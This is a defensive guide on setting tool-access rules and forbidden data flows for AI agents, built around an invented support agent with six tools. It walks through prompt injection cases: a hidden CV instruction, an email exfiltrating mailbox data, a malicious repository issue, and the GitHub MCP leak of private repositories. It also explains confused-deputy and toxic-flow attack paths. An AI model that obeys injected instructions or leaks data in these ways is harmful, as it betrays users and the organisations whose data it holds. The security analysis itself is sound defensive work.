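# Setting rules for AI agents' tool access: how security, platform and development teams agree on forbidden flows

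## What agents, tools and flows are, and which teams are involved

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. A tool is a function the agent can call to read data, change something or send a message, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Organisations connect agents to many systems at once, so data and instructions can pass between systems that people had kept separate. Rules for tool access determine which of these routes, or flows, an agent may use. The strictest rules define forbidden flows, which no agent may use for any task. Several teams have to agree on which flows to forbid, because the people who know what an agent needs are seldom the ones accountable if data leaks.

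### Agents, tools and the protocol that connects them

An AI agent acts on its own output, whereas a person decides what to do with the text a chatbot produces. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes an agentic system as a language model together with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows.

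A user gives an agent a goal, and the agent works out the steps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. It can process the records locally or pass them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the report, but using the hosted service gives the records to another party, which the user may never have considered. Engineers fix a conventional program's possible sequences of calls in code and can test them, whereas an agent puts its sequence together while it runs, partly from what it has just read.

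The common standard for connecting tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Anthropic, November 2024) presented it as a replacement for the custom connections that developers had been writing for every new data source. Whoever runs a system sets up an MCP server, a program that offers the system's functions as tools. The application that hosts the agent fetches each tool's name and description and puts them in the model's context, the text the model reads before it produces its next output. When the model picks a tool, the application sends the server the tool's name and its arguments, such as a search term. The result is added to the context, where it can influence the model's next choice.

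In the Model Context Protocol, tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing each one. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, published on 28 July, says a person "should" always be able to deny a call, but this is only a recommendation, so an application can follow the standard without offering a veto. With that release, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, though this figure counts installations rather than organisations.

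The standard defines the form of a call but not who may make it. *How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access* (Kodwani and Vlasov, 2026) lists what the delivery company had to work out for itself: which agent may call a tool, on whose behalf, with which credential (a password, key or token used to prove identity), and how to withdraw access.

### Flows, sources and sinks

The word "flow" comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security concerned with where data goes after someone has read it. *Flowsh* (2026), a paper on a command shell for agents, gives the example of two items, one readable by users A, B and C and the other by B, C and D. Only B and C may read anything derived from both. This restriction continues to apply as the data is used, whereas an ordinary access permission covers only the moment of reading.

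A flow is a route by which data or instructions pass from one tool through the agent to another. Data flows when the agent looks up a customer's address and puts it in an email. If a sentence on a web page leads the agent to delete a file, that is a flow of instructions, and it can do harm even if no confidential data moves.

A flow starts at a source, which is something the agent reads, and ends at a sink, which is something it sends or changes. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses "source" more narrowly, to mean an attacker's way of influencing the system. The wider meaning is more useful for setting rules because a harmful flow can also start at a store of passwords. Some sinks are easy to overlook, such as following a link, which OpenAI counts as one because the web address an agent requests can carry data to whoever runs the site.

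Untrusted input is text that someone outside the organisation's control could have written, even if the organisation stores it in its own systems. For example, a company's ticket database may require a login but still contain text that strangers typed into a form.

A production secret is a password, key or token that gives access to live systems. It needs separate treatment from other confidential data because a thief can use it to fetch more data for as long as it stays valid. Many organisations do not know how long that is. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, a third of whom were unsure how often their agents' credentials were replaced. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, sponsored the survey.

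### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements. The candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it, and the model does so.

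SQL injection looks like a similar problem. A visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers fixed this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. A language model, by contrast, receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next, regardless of who wrote each part. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to put its user's instructions first, or by marking outside text as data. But David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem as engineers did for databases.

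OpenAI is more hopeful about the models. It says its safety training defeats most of the attacks it knows of, and it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, though not always at an acceptable cost. Attackers have also adapted. In 2025, outside researchers showed the company an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a restructuring but told ChatGPT to take an employee's name and address from the mailbox and submit them to a public URL. The attack worked in half of the tests. Course slides from UT Austin cite another case, EchoLeak, in which one email made Microsoft Copilot send out files.

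Both authors recommend limiting what a deceived agent can do, so their disagreement about future models matters less for access rules. OpenAI compares the agent to a human support worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so the refund software enforces a maximum.

An attacker can use prompt injection to gain the use of an agent's authority. Security researchers call this pattern the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a trusted program into misusing authority that the trickster lacks. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. When a user gave the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output, the compiler wrote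 over the company's billing records.

Hardy could not find a fault in the code that wrote the output. It had been correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. After that, the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to keep the two separate.

An agent with broad permissions is in much the same position. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software patches and can write to any file. An insider with no special rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both, deleting the logs. Engineers can fix a conventional confused deputy by making the program specify whose authority it is using for each action. David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" because it cannot reliably identify whose words it is acting on.

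### Why safe tools can be dangerous together

The damage at Tymshare came from one misplaced permission, but an agent can do damage even when each of its permissions is reasonable on its own. Simon Willison named the best-known dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who controls any of the untrusted content can then get the model to read the private data and send it out.

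Tools are hard to review one at a time. In a March 2026 post about how servers describe their tools, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project argued that nobody can call an email-search tool, for example, safe or dangerous without knowing what else the agent has in the same session. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, and the people who run one server may know nothing about the others.

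Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* describes a hypothetical attack. A development assistant reads the issues that people file against a code repository, fetches the relevant files, and can send web requests because the developers wanted it to help with integration testing. An attacker files an issue claiming that diagnosing a bug requires collecting configuration files and sending them to an outside address. The assistant reads the issue, gathers the files and sends them. Snyk sells products that search for such chains, but the protocol's maintainers, who don't sell a scanner, reason the same way.

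The trifecta describes data theft. If the sink changes something, an attacker may not need private data. For example, untrusted text and a tool that deletes files are enough.

A leak can also happen without an attacker. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can read a secret with one tool and include it in an ordinary post with another while pursuing the task its user set. They work at Redpanda, a vendor with its own system for controlling agents' tool calls, and they trace the problem to borrowed credentials. An employee whose login opens every project normally opens only the one they need for the job, and chooses what to copy elsewhere. An agent with the same login has the same access but not the same judgement. Zhou and Zhang observe that permission to read a document need not include permission to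 transmit it, but a credential that covers both actions does not enforce that distinction.

### The teams and what each stands to lose

The security team investigates breaches and often takes the blame for them. *Who owns AI agent access?*, Help Net Security's account of the Cloud Security Alliance survey, reports that 28% of organisations hold security or IT responsible when an agent does something unintended. Another 25% hold development responsible and 18% the business or product owner, while 15% of respondents did not know. A security team therefore has much to lose if a rule is too loose, and it gains little when an agent can do more.

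The platform team runs the shared connections and credentials. At DoorDash it does this through a gateway, a single entry point between agents and tools. The gateway checks who is calling, shows the agent only approved tools, adds the credential itself so that the agent never holds it, and records the call. More than 200 MCP servers sit behind it, and it handles millions of calls each week. A configuration error in a gateway like this can affect many agents at once. Kodwani and Vlasov warn that if going through the platform team is too slow, developers will connect their agents to the tools directly, where no one can monitor them. Some platform teams already check combinations of tools. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) reports that Amazon's central registry sorts MCP servers by the three elements of the trifecta and scans agents' configurations for dangerous combinations.

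The development team must deliver an agent that works. A missing tool can stop the agent from finishing its task, and a long review can delay the release. Developers also do some of the security work. At Microsoft, they are responsible for configuring which tools an agent can see and what context it shares, and a server must pass security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews before the company publishes it for internal use. Deadlines tend to lead to wider access. In Baron's survey, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, and 43% said that their organisations run agents under shared accounts. An agent running under a shared account gets every permission anyone has ever attached to that account.

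The data owner is the person or group responsible for a data source, and sets the upper limit on what any agent may do with it. The compliance officer determines which laws and industry rules apply to the data and must show auditors or regulators that the organisation follows them.

Few organisations have settled how these people divide the decisions. When Baron asked who mainly determines how agents authenticate and what they can access, 28% named security, 21% development and 19% IT, while 9% said there was no clear owner.

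### The running example

The invented company in this example sells software to other businesses, and anyone can open a support ticket through a form on its public website. Its development team has built a support agent meant to take a ticket from complaint to repair, and has asked for six tools.

| Tool | What the agent can do with it | Place in a flow |
|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Read the text of any public support ticket | Source: untrusted input |
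| Read code | Read the company's private source code | Source: confidential data |
| Read secrets | Read passwords and keys for the live systems | Source: production secrets |
| Read customer records | Look up a customer's account | Source: regulated data |
| Reply to ticket | Send a message to the ticket's author | Sink: external |
| Deploy | Put changed code into production, the live service that customers use | Sink: state-changing |

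Regulated data is data whose handling law or binding industry rules restrict, such as health or payment-card records.

The developers can justify every request. The agent needs the ticket to learn what went wrong and the code to find the fault. It needs the customer's record to see which features the account uses, and a key to reproduce the fault on the live system. It needs the deployment tool so that a person doesn't have to finish each repair by hand, and the reply tool to tell the customer about the repair.

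The platform team would run all six connections and hold the credentials for them. The head of customer service is the data owner for the customer records, and a compliance officer oversees how they are handled. The security team has examined each tool separately and found it fit for its purpose, but nobody has yet listed the flows that the six tools make possible together.

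## Deciding which team decides what

Before the example company lists its flows, it has to decide who can approve or refuse them. The developers know what the support agent needs, the head of customer service knows what is in the customer records, and the security team knows how an attacker might reach those records. If any of them can approve a flow, each may assume that someone else has checked it. But the agent may never do anything useful if they each have a veto. So each decision needs one accountable party, who has the final say when the others disagree and has to explain the decision afterwards.

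In the example, the head of customer service is the data owner for the support tickets. The head of engineering owns the source code, and the manager of the platform team owns the production secrets. A product director approved the support agent and has promised the board that it will shorten repair times.

### Seven decisions and who makes them

The table lists each decision with an example from the support agent and the one party accountable for that decision. If that party is a team, its manager is accountable.

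| Decision | Case in the running example | Accountable | Gives advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify data | Label the customer records as regulated data | Head of customer service | Compliance officer |
| Approve a tool | Connect the deployment tool | Platform team | Security team |
| Set a forbidden flow | Rule on whether a production secret may ever reach a ticket reply | Security team | Data owners, development team |
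| Narrow one agent's access | Hide customer fields that the support agent does not need | Development team | Head of customer service |
| Grant an exception | Let the agent look up more customers than usual during an outage | Head of customer service | Security team, compliance officer |
| Stop an agent | Disable the support agent after a suspicious reply | Security team | Platform team |
| Answer for harm | Account to customers and the board for a leak | Product director | Security team, compliance officer |

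Data owners classify data because they know what it contains and how people use it. The compliance officer tells them which legal restrictions apply. A source may need two labels, one for how confidential its contents are and one for whether outsiders can write to it. Someone who considers only confidentiality may think the tickets are harmless, but they are untrusted input. A wrong label also undermines the rules that depend on it. An enforcement point, software outside the model that checks every tool call before it runs, can hide a field labelled sensitive but will pass on the same data if it is labelled harmless.

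The platform team approves tools because it runs the connections. Approval means that the company trusts a particular version of a tool enough to connect it; which agents may use it is a separate decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions and rechecking it regularly. In their example, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. Its owners add a third-party scheduling component without a thorough review and grant broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on old authorisation decisions, the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time.

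The security team decides which flows to forbid because a flow often involves data that belongs to different people. The platform manager may see no harm in letting an agent read a key to reproduce a fault, and the head of customer service may see none in letting the same agent answer tickets, but neither is responsible for the route by which the key could end up in an answer. The security team can look at the whole route, but it loses little by refusing, so it should have to name the source, the sink and the damage it expects rather than simply reject a tool.

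The development team can narrow its own agent's access without anyone else's consent. It knows the task best, and if it removes too much access, the agent will probably be unable to finish its work. The agencies' example of excessive access is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Developers are well placed to spot this before release.

A controlled flow is one that the company allows only under stated conditions, such as redaction or human approval. An exception relaxes one of those conditions. The data owner grants it, rather than the team asking for it, because that team usually has a deadline to meet. A forbidden flow has no exceptions, so the security team must change the rule before the company can use that flow. The agent should have no part in these decisions. The agencies want system designers or operators to determine when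 an action needs human approval.

The security team can stop an agent without asking first, because a mistaken stop wastes some hours of work and may leave a deployment half finished, but leaked customer data can't be recovered. The platform team carries out the stop by withdrawing the agent's credentials. The agencies also recommend rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and the security team would be responsible for those rules too.

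The product director answers for harm because they chose to use an agent for this work. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, however, organisations named security or IT as responsible more often than the business or product owner.

### Why developers cannot widen their own access

Millstone and colleagues at Redpanda designed an enforcement point that applies this division between data owners and developers through two tiers of rules. The data owner sets the upper limit for every agent in the owner policy. The agent policy holds the rules for one agent and can only narrow what the owner policy allows.

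Every call is denied by default. It becomes eligible only if a rule in the owner policy permits it, and a permit in the agent policy has no effect on its own. For eligible calls, the software applies the stricter of the two policies' results, which may be to deny the call, hold it until an authorised person decides, or permit it. The agent receives only the records and fields that both policies allow, and if the policies cap the number of records differently, the lower cap applies.

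The guarantee has a short mathematical form. Call a request, its arguments and the data that comes back an exchange. Let T(S) be the set of exchanges that owner policy S allows by itself, and let T(S, A) be the set that remains once agent policy A applies as well. Under stated conditions, Millstone and colleagues prove that

T(S, A) ⊆ T(S).

Everything the agent can do under both policies was therefore already possible under the owner policy alone. The credential limits the agent further, because the system behind the tool rejects any request that the credential does not cover.

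Suppose the head of customer service writes an owner policy for the customer records, and the developers write an agent policy in which they request more access than the owner policy allows.

| | Owner policy | Agent policy | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a record | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Export a list of records | Hold for approval | Permit | Hold for approval |
| Change a record | No rule | Permit | Deny |
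| Fields it can see | Plan, features, region | Plan, features, payment history | Plan, features |
| Most records per call | 5 | 50 | 5 |

The developers asked for payment history and the power to change records, and got neither. They also don't get the region field, because they left it off their own list. To get more than the owner policy allows, they would have to persuade the head of customer service to edit it, so the decision would rest with the person accountable for the data.

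Developers can, however, undo their own restrictions. If they delete the agent policy, the agent regains everything the owner policy allows, including the region field. The head of customer service should therefore write an owner policy that would be acceptable for an agent with no policy of its own. If the owner allows more than that, expecting developers to narrow it, the developers in effect decide what the agent can access.

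The proof also depends on how the company runs the system. Every call has to pass through the enforcement point. The platform, not the agent, must attach the agent's identity to each call, because an agent that could state its own identity could escape its narrower policy. Developers must not be able to edit the owner policy. Software can check permit and forbid rules for conflicts or for rules that never take effect, but it cannot tell whether five records per call is the right limit. Millstone and colleagues leave that decision to a person. In their tests, the design greatly reduced forbidden exposures and actions, but agents also fulfilled fewer requests.

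The guarantee covers only one call at a time, which is a more serious limit for this company. The enforcement point could correctly apply one owner policy that lets the agent read a key and another that lets it reply to a ticket, and the agent could still send the key to a stranger. The two-tier design therefore can't replace a security team that looks across sources. If that team forbids the flow, at least one data owner has to withdraw a permission or attach a condition to it.

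### When a lower-level rule can loosen a higher one

GitLab, which hosts source code and the tools for building software from it, has a similar hierarchy. Its projects belong to groups, and administrators can set rules for an agent's tools at both levels. GitLab released the feature as a beta in version 19.1, in June 2026. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes three modes for each tool. "Always Allow" runs the tool without asking for approval, "Always Ask" pauses until the user approves, and "Always Deny" hides the tool from the agent.

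In GitLab, a project's rule overrides the group's rule for the same tool, but it "can only be equal to or stricter than the group-level rule". If the group has set the deployment tool to Always Ask, a project rule can change it to Always Deny but not to Always Allow. Setting a group rule requires the Owner role in the top-level group, while a project's Maintainers can set its project rules. GitLab and Redpanda therefore limit who can widen access in much the same way.

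In GitLab, the person using the agent approves a held action. Millstone and colleagues instead require an authorised approver on a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge, so the data owner can insist that someone other than the user decides. GitLab's rules apply to whole tools, whereas Redpanda's can remove a single field from a record.

GitLab's default is less clear. Its default settings require approval for tools that write or delete, but according to its instructions, a tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow. Administrators should therefore explicitly set the mode of any tool they care about. If the service that looks up the rules has a persistent error, the agent receives no tools.

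GitLab's hierarchy has also had a gap in practice. GitLab's bug report *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform* describes sessions that users started from the command line or a code editor. Administrators could write separate rules for these local sessions, but the software looked up the rules for web sessions instead and asked the user when it found none. As a result, users were prompted even for tools that an administrator had allowed. More seriously, the programs on users' computers also sent their own lists of privileges, and the server accepted them without checking them against the administrators' rules. In principle, a program could have marked an action as approved in advance when the administrator wanted a person to be asked. The proposed fix would stop these programs from granting more than the administrators' rules allow.

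Microsoft uses a different arrangement for its SRE Agent, which helps engineers run cloud systems. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* sets out three levels of rules. Administrators can write "allow", "ask" (require approval) or "deny" rules that apply to every agent and conversation. An agent's author can add rules for that agent, and any user can add rules for a single conversation, but these can only be "allow" rules. The software checks for an administrator's "deny" first, then for an "allow" at any level, then for an administrator's "ask". A user's "allow" therefore bypasses an approval that the administrator wanted. Tools with no matching rule follow the agent's default behaviour, which in many cases is to run.

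With this arrangement, an engineer repairing a failed service at night can skip repeated prompts for a command they have already checked. Administrators do not have to foresee every emergency, and neither authors nor users can override an administrator's denial. With Redpanda's design, the engineer would have to wait for someone with authority over the owner policy. Such delays could also tempt developers to bypass the official route, the risk Kodwani and Vlasov described at DoorDash.

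The drawback of Microsoft's approach is that a central "ask" does not bind the person whose work it interrupts. In the agent's autonomous mode, the software approves such requests automatically. Administrators can also override their own denials by installing a script, called a hook, that examines a call in context. If the hook allows the call, it overrides a central "deny", and the system logs the override.

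The narrowing approach suits the support agent's access to customer records, because the head of customer service can rely on a limit without watching every conversation. The widening approach could suit an internal diagnostic tool with no access to secrets or customer data. A company that uses Microsoft's model for anything more sensitive should write its forbidden flows as denials and restrict who can create hooks.

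### Whether security should own the risk

Besides deciding who can edit a policy, a company has to decide who should bear the consequences of a bad one. One view is that the security team should own all the risk from agents, because it understands the attacks, can compare agents across the company, and will have to investigate whatever goes wrong. A product director may never have heard of prompt injection and has a strong incentive to approve an agent that saves money.

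Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, argues against this in Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), a Help Net Security article. He says the business leader who approved the use should be responsible for the outcome, and the chief information security officer for the limits: what the agent can access, what it may do and how quickly someone can stop it. He says security becomes responsible for business decisions by default when nobody else has been named. Illumio sells software that restricts which systems can connect to each other, so it has an interest in companies setting such limits.

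His division still has a good argument behind it. Whether a faster repair justifies some risk to customers is partly a business question, and the security team has no special knowledge of the repair's value. If that team were responsible for every outcome, its safest course would be to refuse. The product director would get the credit if the agent succeeded and could blame someone else if it caused harm.

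But a business leader can accept risks that mostly fall on other people. If the support agent leaks a production secret, every customer may suffer, including customers of products the director doesn't manage. This is a reason to give the security team the final decision on forbidden flows, even though the director answers for the outcome. Some risks are also too large for one director to accept. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guideline for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations use their registers of technology risks to inform a risk profile for the whole enterprise, with oversight from senior leaders. The product director could accept the risk of a wrong answer to a customer, but the risk of exposing the live systems belongs in that wider profile.

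According to Nandakumara, financial regulators in Britain (under the senior managers regime) and Australia (APRA) already expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. He also says courts and regulators have consistently held the organisation that deployed an agent responsible, rather than the vendor. In his experience, few boards ask who the accountable person is before an agent goes live.

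The survey in Zorz's October 2026 article covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten organisations would let an agent change a production environment with nobody checking its work. Three-quarters had experienced at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year, and about a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval.

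Although 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At the other companies, an accountable director might be unable to find out what an agent did.

When respondents named their two main controls for AI, about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which ranked last. Instructions and constraints built into the AI itself ranked near the top. Because respondents could choose only two answers, a company may define permissions and still not have chosen that option. Even so, the low ranking is hard to reconcile with most respondents' view that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Cequence, which sells security for agents, found a similar gap in a survey with the research firm EMA, in which 94% trusted that their agents did not have too much access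 but only 33% enforced this.

Nandakumara explains that it is hard to say in advance what a new agent should be able to do, and nobody wants to break the workflow that made it useful. Companies plan to tighten access once they understand the agent, but they seldom do. The problem would remain if the security team owned all the risk, but it would shrink if the product director could not launch the agent until the data owners had written their owner policies.

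### What official guidance settles

The most direct official advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In May 2026 they advised organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. They did not say whether the risk owner should be a security chief or a business leader. Their advice is for developers, vendors and operators of agents, and an operator can be a whole company that includes every team in the table.

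The agencies also want organisations to treat AI security as part of ordinary cyber security, using established methods such as access management and incident response. This recommendation doesn't make the security team responsible for all agent risk or for a product director's choices.

They recommend that a central policy decision point, a service that answers whether a request may go ahead, check each action as it happens, so that an agent can't rely on a permission that someone has since withdrawn. The head of customer service, the security team and the developers could still each write their own part of the rules, and the one service could apply them all.

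The guidance also recommends "separation of duties", which usually means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. The agencies apply this to agents by suggesting roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" with clear boundaries, so that the agent that reads material need not be the one that acts on it. A company could follow this advice fully and still let one development team write the owner policy, approve the tools and grant its own exceptions. The company has to take the further step of dividing those decisions between teams itself.

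NIST has concentrated on identity, which accountability depends on. If an employee lends an agent their login, the logs may show the agent's actions as the employee's. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of surveyed organisations could not clearly distinguish what agents did from what people did.

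In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked industry how to identify agents and control what they may do. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo, a NIST identity specialist, in the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST used these comments for an August post, *Back to the Future*, which advises giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The credentials should be short-lived and narrow. The post also warns against relying too much on human approval, because people who see constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading them, which weakens any rule that relies mainly on asking the user.

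The series continued on 27 October with Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Under the August advice, the example company's support agent would stop borrowing an employee's account, so the security team could trace an action to the agent and disable it without locking out the employee. The advice does not cover whether the product director or the security chief should explain that action to customers.

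NIST is also preparing more formal guidance for agents as control overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of systems. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. So far the project has released an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026, but lists no draft of either overlay for agents.

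Until 20 October 2026 the project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. NIST changed the name to follow a September executive order that requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name does not mean that the overlays are for more powerful systems. NIST has not changed its earlier documents, so a compliance officer looking for the agent overlays will need to search under both names.

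## Mapping the flows an agent could take

The example company's security team has the final say on forbidden flows, but for each one it must name the source, the sink and the damage it expects. To do that, the team first needs to know which flows the support agent's six tools make possible. Flow analysis lists these flows and identifies the dangerous ones. The company starts with an inventory of agents, tools and credentials. It then labels each tool, joins the tools into a graph, and lists the paths from untrusted input to a sink.

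### Making the inventory

The platform team can do most of this work because it runs the connections. Snyk builds its maps from the MCP servers, the list of tools each server publishes, the configuration of every model and agent, and the outside systems that the tools reach. For each tool, the example company would also record the approved version, the agents that can call it and the credential it uses.

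The credential needs its own entry because it determines what a tool can reach. If the key for the "Read code" tool opens every repository the company has, the agent can read all of them, not just the faulty product's code. That includes any repository where a developer once left a password. The platform team should look up the key's permissions in the system that issued it, because the tool's name and description may not mention them.

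Developers also install tools on their own machines, so Snyk recommends combining the written description of a company's AI systems with a scan of what people have installed. A tool that appears in the scan but not in the records has no label yet and probably no owner.

### Labelling each tool

The labels show whether an outsider could have written what a tool reads, how sensitive the data it exposes is, and whether it can send or change anything. Data owners set the sensitivity label, since they classify the data. The support agent has one untrusted source (the tickets), three sensitive reads and two sinks (tools that can send or change something).

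*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, uses a simpler scheme. Each tool gets one label for the confidentiality of what it reads and another for that of the place it writes to, and each label is either high or low. A tool that reads private repositories gets a high read label, and one that posts to a public repository gets a low write label. Optional labels list the network addresses, files, environment variables, programs and software libraries that the tool needs. The tool's developer supplies the labels, and whoever deploys the tool can correct them. Ntousakis labels tools instead of individual pieces of data because detailed data labels are hard to maintain at scale.

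Confidentiality labels may not reveal a flow of instructions, such as a ticket containing text that leads the support agent to deploy a harmful change, so the company needs a separate label for trust. It should also treat an unlabelled tool as untrusted, sensitive and able to send data until someone has checked it. The map may then include a few paths that do not exist, but the team can check and remove those, whereas it cannot check a path that is missing from the map.

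### Joining the tools into a graph

The possible flows form a graph in which each tool is a point, and an arrow runs from one tool to another if the first tool's result could influence a call to the second. Every result goes into the agent's context and can influence any later call, so every tool that reads something has an arrow to every other tool.

The security firm Invariant Labs (2025) argues that a security review has to consider every possible combination of tools. Six tools have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, counting the empty one, and each additional tool doubles that number. If the order of the calls matters, six tools can be called in 1,956 different sequences, even if the agent never uses a tool twice.

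The labels reduce this to a short list, because the company is only looking for paths that begin with untrusted input and end at a sink. Suppose an agent has u tools that read untrusted input, s other tools that read sensitive data, and k sinks. The number of paths is

u × s × k + u × k.

There are u × s × k three-step paths, in which untrusted text leads the agent to read sensitive data and then use a sink. There are also u × k two-step paths, which go directly from untrusted text to a sink.

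The list already covers longer routes. If the agent reads the code and then the secrets before it replies, its route contains two of the three-step paths. The order of the reads also makes little difference. If the support agent looks up a customer's record before it opens the ticket, the record is already in the context when the stranger's text arrives, and the attacker only has to get the agent to send it.

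### The support agent's eight paths

The support agent has one untrusted source, three sensitive reads and two sinks. That gives 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 paths that pass through a sensitive read and 1 × 2 = 2 that go directly from the source to a sink, for a total of 8.

| Path | Route | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tickets → code → reply | A stranger receives private source code |
| 2 | Tickets → secrets → reply | A stranger receives a key to the live systems |
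| 3 | Tickets → customer records → reply | A stranger receives a customer's data |
| 4 | Tickets → code → deploy | The agent adds a weakness to the code it is repairing |
| 5 | Tickets → secrets → deploy | A key ends up in code that customers can download |
| 6 | Tickets → customer records → deploy | One customer's data appears in the live service, where others can see it |
| 7 | Tickets → reply | The agent makes a false promise in the company's name |
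| 8 | Tickets → deploy | The agent deploys code that a stranger wrote in the ticket |

The agent uses some of these paths in its ordinary work. It uses path 4 whenever it repairs a fault a customer has reported, and path 3 when it tells customers which features their own account includes. The map shows what the agent could do, but the security team still has to decide which paths to forbid. Paths 1 to 6 can also cause harm without an attacker.

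Snyk suggests asking how a new tool, such as a general web client, would change the set of possible flows. Suppose the developers want the support agent to read documentation online. A tool that fetches any web page reads untrusted input and can also send data out in the addresses it requests. The agent would then have two untrusted sources and three sinks, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 24 paths, three times as many as before.

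### A leak through tools that worked as designed

In May 2025, researchers demonstrated a path much like path 1 on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The attack, described in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), went through GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent work on a user's repositories. The researchers set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one that held a Pacman game. Anyone could file an issue on the public repository, and the researchers filed one containing a prompt injection.

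They then asked Claude Desktop, running the Claude 4 Opus model, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, gathered information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. The pull request included details of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

Ntousakis follows a similar attack call by call. The agent lists the issues, lists the repositories it can open, reads a file in each and writes what it found into a file in the public repository. Each tool works as its developers intended. The issue list is the untrusted source, the file reader performs the sensitive read, and the tool that writes to the public repository is the sink.

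Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reports that the demonstration did not use a bug in the server. The agent could read the private repositories because it was using the user's account. An inventory that listed the tools but not the account the agent used would have missed the connection between the public and private repositories.

By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call, so a careful user could have stopped the leak. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow" instead.

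In August, GitHub (2025) began checking tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords, keys and other secrets. This blocks the kind of leak shown as path 2 in the example. The check would probably not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary is not a credential.

### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs had found the GitHub path with an automated analyser. On 29 July 2025 it published the general method as toxic flow analysis. Snyk defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way out. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), published the same day, divides the method into two steps:

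1. The software builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools. It records how far each tool can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could carry data out.
2. It searches the graph for sequences that would breach security, and scores them.

For the support agent, the software would start with the six tools and their labels. It should then report path 2, which connects a stranger's ticket to a production secret and to a message the stranger will receive.

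Snyk bases the score on the data's classification, how easy the path is to exploit, how much the agent can access and where the data would end up. Leaking production secrets to any outside address would score higher than showing harmless metadata to an internal system. Snyk does not say how it weights these factors, so the security team could not recalculate a score by hand if the developers challenged it.

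The method combines configuration with runtime data (records of what an agent does while it works). The configuration would show that the support agent has a tool for reading code. Runtime data might show that this tool sometimes returns passwords because a developer left them in a file. But runtime data only covers what has already happened, so if nobody has used path 5 yet, the company can find it only from the configuration.

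Snyk's definition is also narrower than the map above. A search that followed it strictly would miss paths 7 and 8, which have no sensitive read. It might also miss paths 4 to 6 if it did not count deployment as a way for data to get out. The example company should therefore keep its own list even if it buys a scanner.

### What the scanner does today

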